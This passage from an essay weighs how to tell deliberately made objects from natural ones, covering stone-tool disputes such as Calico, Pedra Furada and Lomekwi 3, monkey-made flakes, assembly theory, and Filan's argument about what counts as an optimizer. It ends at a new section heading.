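Suppose that one natural piece in 1,000 would convince a specialist. This figure is only an assumption, but it is enough to show how the size of a search affects the result. If *r* is the share of natural pieces that look convincing and *N* is the number examined, then

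**expected number of convincing pieces = N × r**

**chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ**

If nature produces one convincing piece in a thousand, someone who examines 100 pieces has about a 90% chance of finding none. A search of 70,000 should turn up about 70, and chance would rarely take the number below 50 or above 90. Those 70 would include several examples of any form that nature makes fairly often, and the repetition would seem to confirm that somebody had made them.

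*N* has to include every piece that was examined and rejected. Excavators seldom count these, since most go straight onto the spoil heap. Without that count, nobody can tell whether 70 convincing pieces are many or few.

Comparing rates can solve the problem. If people worked at one spot, pieces that look man-made should make up a larger share of the stone there than in similar gravel where nobody worked. Digging more of the same gravel can't solve it, because the number of natural pieces that look man-made grows in proportion to the amount of stone dug.

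### Calico

This matters most at Calico, in California's Mojave Desert. Undisputed artifacts, mostly knapping waste, lie on the surface of the hills there. In 1963 Louis Leakey, known for his discoveries of early human fossils and tools in East Africa, suggested digging into the gravel underneath to look for older ones. The excavators found pieces much cruder than the artifacts on the surface.

According to *The Calico Site* (Haynes 1973), by 1968 Leakey and his associates had accepted about 200 pieces of chert or chalcedony as artifacts, selected from many thousands that they considered natural. They also counted several hundred more as artifacts because these lay near the first group, but that proximity is not independent evidence that people made either group.

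The gravel's age made the prior odds of human work very low. Haynes estimated it was at least 500,000 years old, and later tests dated its base to about 200,000 years ago. Nobody had found reliable traces of people in the Americas from near either date.

#### Haynes's case for a natural origin

Mudflows had carried the chert two to four miles from its outcrops, together with cobbles of tough igneous rock. Knappers often choose such rock for hammers. Haynes traced what could have happened to a piece of chert on the way:

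1. Frost, heat, roots and earth movements broke it from the outcrop with sharp edges.
2. It fell or slid down steep slopes, hitting other stones hard enough to leave bulbs and battered edges.
3. Water and mud tumbled it for miles. If it lodged in a stream bed, passing stones struck whichever edge stuck out.
4. After burial, other stones pressed against it and could flake it again.
5. Erosion exposed it, and the process started over, which could explain scars of different ages on one piece.

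Once a piece of stone had an edge of less than 90 degrees, the next blow was more likely to knock a flake off it. Natural flaking could therefore tend to occur on the same kinds of edges that knappers choose.

Haynes also examined some of the best specimens. One was a curved, blade-like flake. Experiments had shown that a single blow could detach such a flake from a stone of the right shape, although it seemed to need two to four. Another was a piece of yellow jasper with a beak and hollowed, finely chipped edges. A rounded pebble pressing on an edge can remove a whole row of chips at once, so three such events could have shaped the piece. Haynes doubted that three such events on one stone were significant, given how much chert the mudflows had moved, but said that a statistical study would be more objective.

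The pieces graded smoothly from probable artifacts through possible ones to plain broken stones, and some of the rejects arguably looked as good as some of the catalogued pieces. We would expect this gradation if someone had picked the most artifact-like stones from a natural range. But it is weaker evidence against human manufacture than it looks, because crude knapping also produces a lot of shapeless waste.

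Lightning was another possible cause. Dempsey (2009), in *Calico*, describes a forgotten 1938 experiment. Researchers took six rocks from the Calico Hills to a high-voltage laboratory and knocked two spalls off one of them. The spalls matched pieces they had found on the surface, in the same area where Leakey's team later dug. The experiment shows that lightning can produce flake-like pieces from the local rock, but lightning would not readily explain thousands of pieces at depths of 20 feet or more.

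#### The control pits

In 1967 the excavators dug two control pits upslope from their three main excavations, the "master pits". Hardaker reports that the first control pit went down more than 80 feet and produced only several dozen fractured pieces, while the second produced nothing that met Leakey's standards. The master pits had produced over 70,000 fractured pieces. Hardaker estimates that broken stone was perhaps hundreds of times denser in the master pits, and argues that no natural process would have been so local.

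Haynes thought the control pits were a poor test because they passed through a different deposit, with different sizes and kinds of stone and, as Oakley had noticed, much less chert. If one piece of chert in 1,000 looks worked in both deposits, a master pit with 50,000 pieces will yield about 50 convincing ones, while a control pit with 500 will probably yield none. A more useful test would compare the proportion of chert that looks worked in gravel of the same kind.

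Haynes proposed a test. Several specialists would each pick out the pieces they would accept without question at a known archaeological site, and pieces that a majority picked would count as artifacts. Researchers would then calculate the share of artifacts among the chert in each size range and check whether it was higher in the master pits than in many small pits elsewhere in the same gravel. The test would be fairer still if the specialists did not know which pit each stone came from.

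According to Hardaker, smaller test pits dug later were "virtually sterile", but their results were still unpublished in 2009. If those pits reached gravel with as much chert as the gravel in the master pits, they would be the best evidence for human work at Calico.

#### Angles, counts and the 70,000 pieces

Later studies tried to settle the dispute by measurement. In 1979 Duvall and Venner compared edge angles on Calico flakes with those in Clovis and other early American collections, and concluded that the Calico pieces were natural. Critics answered that a primitive industry need not resemble the work of such skilled knappers. In 1982 Payen used the Barnes test and also concluded that the pieces were natural. Hardaker thinks both studies failed because they ignored bipolar knapping.

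Hardaker's own counts weaken that objection. They include 130 bipolar cores and 158 bipolar flakes, together about 3% of the roughly 10,000 identified pieces, excluding debitage (small waste from knapping). So little bipolar work could not have raised the share of wide angles by much. But Hardaker inspected each piece only briefly and may have put some bipolar pieces in other categories.

Patterson and colleagues, whose 1987 study Hardaker summarises, instead compared 473 Calico flakes with flakes they had struck themselves. They found that 26% of the Calico flakes had distinct bulbs, 70% had no cortex and 47% had at least two scars from earlier flakes. Nearly all the platform angles were acute. The flakes resemble knapped ones on these measures, but calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the same figures for naturally broken chert from this gravel. Battering over miles of transport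 would also strip the cortex from many naturally broken pieces.

The condition of the flakes' edges is a better argument. Hardaker judged at least 80% of the edges to be in fairly good shape, and some were still sharp, which is surprising if the flakes had tumbled for miles among cobbles. This argument is weaker for pieces that broke near the end of the journey. Dense clusters of small fragments are also hard to explain by a long journey. One cluster contained 525 fragments, and the fragments in the clusters came from several source rocks. Haynes thought running water could have sorted and concentrated them.

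Hardaker also notes that nobody found pieces that fitted together, although Leakey had told the excavators to watch for stones that had broken in the ground. This counts against breakage after burial, but also against Patterson's conclusion that people knapped the flakes on the spot. A workshop with some 62,000 pieces of waste should contain many refits, as the hearth layer at Lagar Velho did. Hardaker allowed that later study might find refits at Calico, so a systematic search would be worthwhile.

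Hardaker counted 336 notched pieces, 327 hollow scrapers, 23 bifaces and three hand-axes among more than 73,000 pieces. If the pieces broke naturally, forms that require more coordinated blows should be rarer, and a notch may need only one blow. A casual knapper's leavings would show the same trend, so these counts alone do not establish whether the pieces were knapped. But the hundreds of notches are no reason to reject a natural origin, because natural breakage would only need to notch about one piece in 220.

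Hardaker argues that defenders of Calico "only have to be right once", while critics have to explain every piece. A single genuine artifact in the undisturbed gravel would indeed prove that people were there, but a piece picked from 70,000 has to be extraordinary to count as proof. If natural processes produced an equally good piece only once in 70,000, there would still be a 63% chance of finding at least one. For that chance to fall to 1%, natural pieces of this quality would have to occur only once in 7 million.

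Critics suspected the excavators of "form selection", or keeping natural stones that looked like tools. Hardaker replies that Leakey made the final decision on the first 55,000 or so pieces, and that nobody had accused Leakey of misidentifying tools for 40 years. But expertise does not remove the effect of selecting from so many stones. An expert who picks the best few hundred from many thousands of natural stones will end up with a collection that looks more like tools than a beginner's would.

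Hardaker's last challenge to critics was that none had found a natural deposit like Calico. Belle Assise, Grays and the dry valley in Oman are all natural deposits with many tool-like pieces, though none exactly matches a mudflow of chert and igneous cobbles. Haynes, whom Hardaker quotes, was "inclined to suspect" that all the Calico pieces were natural but was not convinced. His view still seems about right, because the prior odds of human manufacture were so low and nobody has compared the rate of tool-like pieces at Calico with the rate in matching gravel.

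### Three more disputes in the Americas

Pedra Furada is a sandstone rockshelter in Serra da Capivara National Park, in north-eastern Brazil. Niède Guidon's team reported quartz and quartzite tools there that were more than 30,000 years old. The strongest objection is that the cliff above contains cobbles, which break when they fall. In 2022, Eren and colleagues documented quartzite cobbles in the park that had clear flake scars but were still embedded in a conglomerate cliff. Other cobbles had fallen on them, some from several tens of metres up. People can't have made these scars if the cobbles never left the cliff, so rockfall in this area can make convincing cores. This doesn't show how many of the pieces in the shelter were made by rockfall. Capuchin monkeys in the region also break stones, so they are another possible source of the pieces.

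The claim about the Cerutti mastodon in San Diego is different because it does not depend on flaked tools. In 2017 a team led by Steven Holen claimed that somebody had used cobbles to break a mastodon's bones there about 130,000 years ago. Critics said the team had relied mainly on bone-breaking experiments and had not properly assessed natural explanations. In *Disparate Perspectives on Evidence from the Cerutti Mastodon Site* (2017), Holen replied that the experiments only showed what breaking such bones requires, and that the conclusion rested on the sediments, wear on the stones, breaks in the bones, refitted pieces and comparisons with other sites. The ground was also nearly flat, with no slope from which stones could have fallen or rolled.

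Rockfall, the main difficulty at Pedra Furada, is an unlikely explanation here because the ground is flat. Flat ground does not rule out trampling, or damage from heavy construction vehicles, which some critics blame because roadworks had exposed the bones. The team's other lines of evidence may also not be independent, since a heavy weight that pressed a buried cobble against a bone could break both and leave the fragments close enough to refit. Because there is no other accepted trace of people in the Americas for about 100,000 years afterwards, the evidence has to be very strong to make a human explanation probable.

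At Chiquihuite Cave in Mexico, Ciprian Ardelean's team reported in 2020 some 1,900 limestone artifacts, the oldest around 30,000 years old. But limestone also breaks off cave walls naturally, and these pieces may have formed that way. The team's best reply is that most of them are a recrystallised limestone unlike the ordinary rock of the walls, which would suggest that people had selected it. Critics think this stone could also have come from the cave. The finds include a supposed discoid core, but one of the 14 stones from Antarctica has much the same pattern of scars, so the core is not proof of human work. The source of the stone matters more. If the recrystallised limestone came from outside the cave and no natural process could have brought it in, the case for people would be much stronger, even if every piece were shapeless.

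### A small collection in a Polish cave

The main evidence at Tunel Wielki Cave, north of Kraków, is stone foreign to the site. Kot, Berto and colleagues argue in *Frontiers of the Lower Palaeolithic expansion in Europe* (2022) that people made flint tools there between about 560,000 and 420,000 years ago, earlier than at almost any other site in Poland. Excavators found 43 pieces in 1967 and 1968 and another 118 in 2018, but 116 of the later pieces came from sieving the sediment and were mostly chips and small chunks.

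The cave's limestone contains no natural flint. The nearest sources are now at the bottom of the gorge, about 50 metres below, and in clay along the edge of the neighbouring valley. The cave is near the top of a ridge, with only a small plateau above it, so sediment could not easily have washed in. The few dozen pieces found here are better evidence of people than a much larger number from the chert gravel at Calico, because the cave had no pile of natural flint from which excavators could pick the best pieces.

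This argument holds only if the ridge stood above its surroundings when the flint arrived. In half a million years, valleys can deepen and a plateau can lose its soil and clay. Kot and colleagues reject the possibility that sediment moved in from outside, partly because no one has found similar loam outside caves in the region.

The flints also have marks of knapping. Several cores have crushed ends or scars running in from both ends, which is consistent with bipolar knapping, and seven flakes have part of a Hertzian cone at the point of impact. The team also identifies three flakes as deliberately retouched, but this is much less certain because later damage has chipped or worn almost every edge in the collection. In another cave in the region, researchers have attributed similar false retouch to the swelling and shrinking of frozen ground.

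The date is easier to doubt than the knapping. Kot and colleagues date the flints by the animals found in the same layers, including an extinct jaguar and an early wolf. A cave bear's tooth from one of the lower layers gave a date of only about 48,000 years. The team rejects that date because the species was older and the tooth had probably kept absorbing uranium from the sediment. But the cave was mainly a carnivores' den, none of the bones has cut marks, and the loam layers have all crept towards a shaft in the floor. Of the 43 older finds, 26 came from the main layer, 13 from below it and four from above. The team thinks that creep spread them from one original layer, but it could also have mixed later tools with older bones. The 1960s excavators had thought the flints were much younger.

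### Classification by machine

Since specialists disagree about so many collections, some researchers have tried to replace their judgment with measurement. In *Quantifying Traces of Tool Use* (2014), Caruana, Carvalho and colleagues studied the pits and crushing on stones used for pounding, as the Cerutti cobbles supposedly were. They laser-scanned 20 modern hammerstones, 19 ancient ones from Kenya and 11 river cobbles with natural pits, then used landscape-mapping software to find clusters of tiny peaks and hollows on each surface.

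Water-worn pits tended to be round with smooth floors, while hammering crushed the stone into many small peaks. Caruana and colleagues compared the ratio of peaks to hollows in 20 modern hammerstones and 11 natural cobbles, which gives 220 pairs of one hammerstone and one cobble. The hammerstone had the higher ratio in all but 14 pairs (Mann-Whitney U = 14), or about 94% of them. For the ancient stones the figure was about 82%.

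The comparison between modern hammerstones and natural stones was fair because the hammerstones had started as undamaged cobbles from the same South African river. The ancient stones, however, were a different type of rock from a different country. Archaeologists had also classed them as hammerstones because they resembled experimental ones, so those two groups were bound to agree to some extent. Another test in the paper treats 183 patches of natural damage as separate observations, although they came from only 11 cobbles. Caruana and colleagues limited the study to fine-grained igneous rock and give no error rate for classifying a new stone. They recommend using the method alongside evidence about the stone's context and other features.

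*Machine learning for stone artifact identification* (2022) reports an error rate for telling flaked artifacts from natural rocks. Joshua Emmitt and colleagues trained a neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns from examples, on photographs of 3,868 flaked artifacts and 2,901 natural rocks from Egypt, Australia and New Zealand. The network correctly classified all 965 photographs held back for testing. Two people who saw only the photographs scored 99.4% and 94.8%, or about six and 50 mistakes.

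The rocks in this test were much easier to classify than those at a disputed site. Emmitt and colleagues separated stones with conchoidal fractures from stones without them, and they acknowledge that nature can produce such fractures. Their network therefore never had to distinguish a knapped flake from a natural one. It would probably class many of the Antarctic stones as artifacts, because they have the conchoidal fractures it learned to detect.

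The network may also have learned to recognise types of rock. Of the 2,901 natural stones, 2,342 were basalt, while none of the artifacts was. A rule that called basalt natural and everything else an artifact would have been right about 92% of the time without using flake scars. Nearly all the natural stones also came from New Zealand, and none came from Australia. Emmitt and colleagues did try to keep the network from relying on the background of the photographs. Most of the rocks had white laboratory backgrounds, so they photographed 1,442 of them on sand.

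The classifier made no mistakes on the 268 natural rocks in the test, but even on equally easy material, its true rate of false artifacts could still be as high as about 1.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would mistake nearly 800 of 70,000 natural stones for artifacts. To find out whether a classifier works at a new site, researchers would have to train it without any stones from that site, then test it on knapped and naturally flaked pieces of the same local rock.

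## Optimized results without a maker who aimed at them

Even a perfect method of telling struck stones from naturally broken ones would not show that whoever struck them wanted a flake, because the stone might have broken during some other job. Archaeologists already knew that chimpanzees sometimes chip their stones while cracking nuts, but those fragments mostly lack the marks of knapping. Two groups of monkeys have since produced fragments that look much more like knapped flakes.

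### Flakes that nobody wanted

In Serra da Capivara National Park in Brazil, wild bearded capuchins pound quartzite cobbles against other cobbles set in a cliff. Proffitt, Luncz and colleagues (2016) showed in *Wild monkeys flake stone tools* that the monkeys break the stones deliberately but produce the sharp flakes and cores unintentionally. The University of Oxford's *Monkeys are seen making stone flakes so humans are ‘not unique’* (2016) reports that the team examined 111 broken stones and that about half of the flakes had conchoidal fractures. No monkey tried to cut or scrape with a flake. The capuchins may want mineral dust or lichen, and Scientific American's *Wild Monkeys’ Stone “Tools” Force a Rethink of Human Uniqueness* describes them pausing to lick the pounded rock. The one monkey that took an interest in a flake put it on the rock and tried to smash it.

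Long-tailed macaques on an island in southern Thailand make stone flakes unintentionally when they crack oil palm nuts on limestone anvils, because stray blows chip the hammer or the anvil. *Wild macaques challenge the origin of intentional tool production* (Proffitt, Reeves and colleagues, 2023) reports on 1,119 pieces collected from 40 nut-cracking spots, including 133 complete flakes and 27 hammerstones with flake scars. About three-quarters of the flakes had clear bulbs of percussion, and nearly as many had scars from earlier flakes on the outer face. The average angle between platform and outer face was 81 degrees, which would suit a knapper.

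A row of scars along one edge is usually better evidence of a knapper than a bulb of percussion is. But a monkey that keeps the same grip on its hammer strikes repeatedly with the same edge, and if that edge is under 90 degrees, flakes come off in sequence. One macaque hammer had lost more than 20 flakes. About a quarter of the flaked hammers had scars on more than one face, because the monkeys had turned them. Signs that a core was turned between blows rule out a stone wedged in the ground, but not an animal pounding something.

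The evidence that the macaques did not want the flakes is that nobody has seen one use a flake. But the team had only about 100 hours of camera footage, and if macaques used a flake once every 50 hours on average, there would be a 14% chance of recording no use at all. The footage is therefore stronger evidence against routine use than against occasional use.

How the animals treat their stones is more informative. The macaques show little preference for hammers of any particular size, weight or shape. In *Flake production*, a later study of nut-cracking by yellow-breasted capuchins, Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025) compared the hammers with 167 stones lying nearby and found no difference in size, weight or shape. We would expect a knapper to be more selective. *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees*, by Arroyo, Hirata and colleagues (2016), distinguishes between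 hitting a core to fracture it, as a knapper does, and trying to hit a nut.

Unbreakable stones would distinguish a knapper from a nut-cracker. The knapper would have to look for other stones, but the nut-cracker could carry on as before. Some chimpanzees are already in a similar situation. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* reports that certain groups crack nuts with wooden clubs on tree roots, which gets them the nut without any stone flakes. By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, which this test applies, cracking nuts is goal-directed and the goal is food.

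### How close the monkeys come to early humans

Proffitt and colleagues compared the macaque flakes with Oldowan ones by replacing a growing share of the flakes in samples from Oldowan sites with random macaque flakes, until a statistical test could tell the mixture from the original. The macaque paper's results section gives the share they could replace before this happened as 30 to 70%, while its discussion gives 20 to 30%. Neither range is an estimate of how many real Oldowan flakes were accidents. Both also depend on sample size. The team limited each sample to the size of the smallest collection, and modest differences are hard to detect in small samples.

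The macaque flakes were, however, smaller and thicker than the flakes from most early sites, and they had fewer trimmed platforms. They also had less cutting edge for their weight than the flakes from any other site in the comparison. This last difference is the most interesting because only somebody who wanted to cut would have a reason to get more edge out of each gram of stone. A bulb, by contrast, is evidence of a hard blow, which both pounding and knapping involve.

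The yellow-breasted capuchins at Fazenda Matos, a farm in south-eastern Brazil, crack nuts by standing upright, raising a hammer to head height in both hands and bringing it down with little control. Proffitt and colleagues collected 357 pieces from 11 of their nut-cracking sites. A single monkey flake can be mistaken for an Oldowan one, but whole collections differ. The monkeys' flakes vary more in size, have steeper platforms, more often have an outer face fully covered in cortex, and come mostly from cores flaked on only one face.

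A collection can differ from the Oldowan and still look human-made. When the team plotted collections by features such as core size and number of scars, Fazenda Matos fell among those of the Early Acheulean, a later and more skilled human tradition known for large cutting tools. An archaeologist who found the stones without seeing the monkeys might attribute them to an unfamiliar group of early people. One large flake had three neat scars in a row along its edge, as if someone had retouched it, but the scars probably formed when a monkey reused the flake as a small hammer.

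### Lomekwi 3 and the Brazilian claims

At Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, Sonia Harmand's team found large cores and flakes about 3.3 million years old, some 400,000 years older than the earliest Oldowan tools. If the team's interpretation is right, they are the oldest known stone tools. Critics have questioned whether the stones were in place in the dated layer. It is also uncertain whether the makers wanted flakes, since monkeys produce them unintentionally.

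Harmand told Scientific American that the capuchins' flakes would not look out of place among the simplest Oldowan tools, but that the Lomekwi pieces are far larger and of denser rock. These differences are a fair reason to doubt that a small monkey made the Lomekwi pieces, but a weaker reason to think that anyone intended them, because a stronger animal pounding with bigger stones would also knock off bigger flakes. Proffitt and colleagues conclude from the Fazenda Matos finds that the size of cores and flakes depends more on the raw material than on the user's body or skill. The macaque paper's comparison with Lomekwi is weak because some of its data came from 3D models of only three flakes.

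The archaeologist Hélène Roche replied that the monkeys should not raise suspicions about early African tools in general. Archaeologists have studied hundreds of collections of these tools, and many were found with cut-marked bones or with fossils of human ancestors. This is a good defence of the Oldowan but a weaker one of Lomekwi 3, because evidence from later sites cannot show what happened there. Another archaeologist, Wil Roebroeks, said "we have no clue" who made the material at either Lomekwi or Gona.

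Proffitt and colleagues suggest using battering to judge whether flakes were made intentionally. The more battering a collection shows, the more likely it is that pounding produced its flakes. At early Oldowan sites, the cores lack battering on their platforms and flakes dominate. After two million years ago, toolmakers often chose fine-grained rock for flakes and harder rock for hammers. The Lomekwi stones have traces of both pounding and flaking. A toolmaker who did both could have produced them, but accidental flaking is a much more plausible explanation there than at Gona. Smithsonian Magazine's *Stone Flakes Made by Monkeys Raise Questions About Early Human Tools* quotes Proffitt telling New Scientist that he would not go so far as to call all the old material unintentional.

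In Brazil, some researchers suspect that monkeys made the stones, whether or not they meant to. Agnolin and Agnolin (2022), in *Holocene capuchin-monkey stone tool deposits shed doubts on the human origin*, compared capuchin deposits with the country's supposed ice-age sites, and in a statement from CONICET, Argentina's national research council, they attribute the sites to monkeys. This would fit their view that people reached the area only 13,000 or 14,000 years ago. But the capuchins' known record in the park goes back only about 3,000 years (Greshko 2019, *These monkeys are 3,000 years into their own 'Stone Age'*), so the argument requires monkeys to have been breaking stones there for many times longer than anyone has shown. That is possible, since few people have looked for older monkey sites.

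Eric Boëda, who led excavations at Pedra Furada, answered that the artifacts are more complex and varied than the capuchins' "mere splinters" and have traces of use on meat and plants. The traces of use are the stronger argument, because neither a rockfall nor monkeys that ignore their flakes would leave such traces. They would be stronger evidence than any number of flake scars if other specialists could confirm them on many pieces without knowing which stones came from the site.

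### Tools that nobody made

Traces of use, however, would not show whether anyone made the edge, because a person can cut meat with a stone that a river broke. Eren and colleagues call a naturally produced sharp stone a naturalith if people used it, or could have used it, as a cutting tool. They propose that hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) used naturaliths long before they made any flakes, perhaps for hundreds of thousands or even millions of years.

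On this account, knapping developed in stages:

1. Hominins smashed bones to get at the marrow.
2. The smashed bones left sharp splinters beside the carcass, and hominins used them to cut meat.
3. Somebody butchering an animal picked up a sharp natural stone, which cut better than bone. Others copied this and began to look for such stones and carry them.
4. Hominins who already knew how to smash things, and already wanted sharp stones, started striking stone to get them.

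The last stage would have been worth the effort wherever natural edges were scarce, blunt or the wrong shape. Knappers would also have started with a good idea of what they wanted, which might explain why the early work at Gona looks so competent.

The main rival account is that hominins noticed the flakes they had knocked off by accident. Eren and colleagues object that accidental flakes from nut-cracking turn up next to nuts, where there is nothing to cut. They cite a count by Gürbüz and Lycett, in which moving these flakes to a carcass requires at least six changes of behaviour, while using bone splinters at the carcass requires three. Such a count is a rough guide at best, since three unlikely changes can be less probable than six likely ones. Evidence from wild chimpanzees does lend some support to the idea that the need to cut came first. They do not cut with the fragments they knock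 off, and the usual explanation is that their teeth are sharp enough.

The proposal is hard to test because it predicts early tools that look exactly like geofacts. Signs of knapping therefore can't help, but several other kinds of evidence might.

| Evidence | What it could show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut marks on bones | Somebody cut meat with a sharp edge | Trampling; a bone splinter or a knapped flake |
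| Microscopic wear and edge damage | Somebody used this stone | Movement in the ground; trampling |
| Stone far from its source | Somebody chose and carried it | Rivers, ice or slopes |

Bones from Dikika in Ethiopia, about 3.4 million years old, have marks that some researchers attribute to butchery and others dispute. If hominins made the marks, they may have used natural stones. Experiments suggest that bone splinters leave fewer and shallower marks than stone flakes do, so the marks might help show whether bone or stone made them. Eren and colleagues list how cuts from natural and knapped stones compare as an open question.

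A convincing find would combine several of these. One example would be a naturally broken flake of foreign rock, with cutting wear on its best edge, lying in fine mud next to a cut-marked bone. If the broken surface had weathered before the wear formed, the flake broke long before somebody used it. It could still be an earlier knapper's flake that somebody had picked up again, so the find would be more convincing if the site were older than any known knapping.

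In a statement from the Cleveland Museum of Natural History (2025), Eren calls the hypothesis the most parsimonious yet for the origin of stone technology, but adds that this does not make it correct. He wants archaeologists to look for used natural stones between three and six million years old. The paper also acknowledges that evidence of common natural edges, or even of hominins using them, would not prove that knapping began this way.

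A used naturalith does not meet the standard definition of an artifact, because nobody modified it to make the edge. But an agent may have chosen it and carried it to where it was found. If someone looks through a thousand broken stones and carries home the ten sharpest, those ten will be far sharper than a random sample, although nature made every edge. The evidence of a goal is the difference between the collected stones and the gravel they came from, which an archaeologist who studied only the flake scars would miss.

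### Selection without foresight

A pile can also end up with unusually sharp objects in it without anyone choosing them. Natural selection sorts living things this way. It requires that organisms vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Useful variants then become more common, and because later variation starts from them, the results accumulate.

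A complex structure is far more likely to arise if each step builds on earlier successes. Suppose a structure needs 20 features, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing in a given generation (both figures are invented). The chance that all 20 appear together in a given generation is 1 in 10²⁰. But if each feature stays once it has appeared, the last one arrives after about 35 generations on average. Real populations are slower, because a useful variant takes time to spread and often dies out by chance. The calculation also assumes that each feature is useful before the others arrive, since selection would not otherwise preserve it.

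The eye, Paley's favourite example, shows how a structure with many fitted parts can meet this condition. In *A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve* (1994), Nilsson and Pelger modelled an eye that starts as a flat patch of light-sensitive cells. If the patch sinks into a pit, the walls shade some of the cells and the animal can tell roughly where light is coming from. A deeper pit with a narrower opening forms a crude image, and denser material in the opening begins to focus it. Nilsson and Pelger divided the path into 1,829 changes of 1% each, with vision improving throughout. Using cautious assumptions about heredity and the strength of selection, they estimated that the process would take fewer than 364,000 generations. The model covers the eye's shape and starts with the light-sensitive cells already in place, but it shows why the chance of all the parts coming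 together at once is the wrong baseline.

Natural selection is an optimizer under the broad definition, but it has no foresight. An engineer can reject a bad design on paper or accept a worse machine this year to build a better one next year. Selection favours traits that work now, and it builds on whatever earlier generations left.

This limitation can leave a trace. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run across the front of the light-sensitive layer and leave through a gap in it, which causes the blind spot. An octopus's fibres run behind the layer, so it has no blind spot. The nerve to a giraffe's voice box runs from the head down into the chest, loops around an artery near the heart and climbs back up, because it follows a route that was short in the giraffe's fish-like ancestors. Such features are much more likely if structures developed by small changes than if somebody planned them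 from scratch. They are weaker evidence against a maker who modifies old designs, as human engineers often do.

### Counting the steps

The chemist Lee Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and others developed assembly theory in an attempt to distinguish the products of selection from those of chance by measurement. They designed it for finding life on other planets, where nobody knows what the organisms would be made of. *Identifying Molecules as Biosignatures with Assembly Theory and Mass Spectrometry* (Marshall et al., 2021) proposed that a molecule is a sign of life if it is abundant and takes more than about 15 steps to build.

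The number of steps is the assembly index. To find it, start with the basic units and join two things at a time. Anything already built can be used again at no extra cost. The index is the smallest number of joins that gives the finished object. Words illustrate the rule, with letters as the units:

| Object | One shortest route | Assembly index |
|---|---|---|
| AAAAAAAA | AA, AAAA, AAAAAAAA | 3 |
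| BANANA | BA, NA, BANA, BANANA | 4 |
| ABCDEFGH | Add one letter at a time | 7 |
| ABRACADABRA | Build ABRA, add C, A and D, then add ABRA again | 7 |

A large object can still have a low index if it is simply repetitive, like a long chain of identical units. Fifteen joins can produce a row of 32,768 identical letters by doubling the row each time, but a row of only 16 letters if all are different.

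For molecules, the units are the bonds between atoms. Marshall and colleagues calculated the index for millions of molecules, then showed that they could estimate it with a mass spectrometer, which breaks up a molecule and records the fragments. Molecules with a higher index tend to produce a greater number of different fragments. The team tested living, dead and non-living material, including bacteria, yeast and an extract from a meteorite. Only samples that came from life had molecules above the threshold.

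Abundance matters because a single complicated molecule might have formed by chance. Each join offers many possible partners, so as the number of joins rises, random chemistry spreads its products over more kinds of molecule. Large numbers of one high-index molecule therefore suggest that something keeps making it. A low index doesn't show whether a molecule came from a living thing, since living things are also full of simple molecules such as water.

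Minerals provided the first serious challenge to the threshold. In *Molecular Assembly Indices of Mineral Heteropolyanions* (2024), Hazen and colleagues calculated the index for molecule-like clusters that form in water and then build into crystals. The most complex clusters, found in the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite, reached 21, though they don't need life to form. Hazen and colleagues concluded that an index of 15 or more is not an unambiguous sign of life.

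Walker and colleagues (2024) replied in *Experimentally Measured Assembly Indices Are Required to Determine the Threshold for Life* that the figure of 15 was an experimental finding about organic molecules, not a requirement of the theory. They said that inorganic clusters might have a different threshold, which would have to be measured, and that Hazen and colleagues had only calculated the clusters' indices. This reply protects the result for organic molecules but makes it much less appealing. If every kind of chemistry needs its own threshold, a scientist has to know what those ingredients can form without life before interpreting the score, just as an archaeologist has to know what shapes local gravel can take without toolmakers.

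A second criticism is that the index may be unnecessary. In *On the Salient Limitations of the Methods of Assembly Theory*, Uthamacumaran and colleagues (2024) applied ordinary data-compression methods, which shorten a file by exploiting its repetitions, to the same kind of data. These methods separated living from non-living samples at least as well as the assembly index did. Kempes and colleagues (2024), including Cronin and Walker, replied in *Assembly Theory and Its Relationship with Computational Complexity* that the index is mathematically distinct from compression and ranks some objects differently. They also stressed that the index describes how an object could be physically built, and that the theory combines it with the number of copies of the object.

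To find out which of the two measures detects life better, researchers would have to test both on new samples, including complex non-living ones, with both methods fixed in advance. Showing that the measures differ is not enough. The critics' result weakens the case for counting complexity in this particular way, but it does not refute the idea that abundant complex molecules need an explanation.

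Even a perfect threshold would not distinguish selection from design. A plant evolved to make paclitaxel, a complicated molecule used as a cancer drug, and chemists have also made it deliberately. The molecule has the same index either way. A high index would therefore be evidence that life was involved at some point in the molecule's history, but would not show whether anyone had aimed to make it.

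### The bottle cap and the liver

The molecule need not be trying to do anything, whatever made it. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the AI researcher Daniel Filan considers the tempting definition that a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or acted randomly. Filan wanted a way to tell whether a piece of software contains an optimizer, ideally before anyone runs it.

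A bottle cap satisfies this definition, because much less water would stay in the bottle if the cap were missing or had a hole in it. But Hubinger and colleagues noted that the cap does no searching of its own. One could fix the definition by adding that a system isn't an optimizer if a simpler description of it is enough. That would exclude the cap, which can be described as "a rigid disc of this shape".

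That reply doesn't work for Filan's other example, the liver, which is far too complicated to describe so briefly. Without a working liver, Filan would die and stop earning money, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make Filan's bank balance much larger. The tempting definition therefore counts the liver as a superb optimizer of the bank balance. Filan thinks this is plainly wrong, and that it makes more sense to say the liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

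The definition fails because removing a part shows what depends on it, and many things depend on a liver. Filan explains that a liver is linked to its owner's income because evolution favoured bodies that survive and reproduce, and a living body can earn a salary. If the owner's employer started paying for different work, the owner might learn to do it, but the liver would keep working as before.

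The liver may still optimize something else. It stores sugar after a meal and releases it between meals, which helps keep blood sugar within a narrow range. This counts as optimization under the broad definition, and the liver is also a product of optimization by natural selection. The bottle cap is a product of optimization too, but it does not optimize anything. The claim that something is an optimizer is therefore incomplete without a description of what it optimizes.

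Filan suggests, without offering a finished definition, that a good one would look at how a system works inside. Gradient ascent, a procedure that repeatedly takes a small step in whichever direction improves a score, is recognisable as optimization from its rules alone. Alex Flint has since proposed checking whether a system keeps heading for the same small set of states after something disturbs it. A flint scraper fails both tests because it has no procedure for improving its edge, and a chipped edge stays chipped until somebody resharpens it.

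## Measuring optimization in bits

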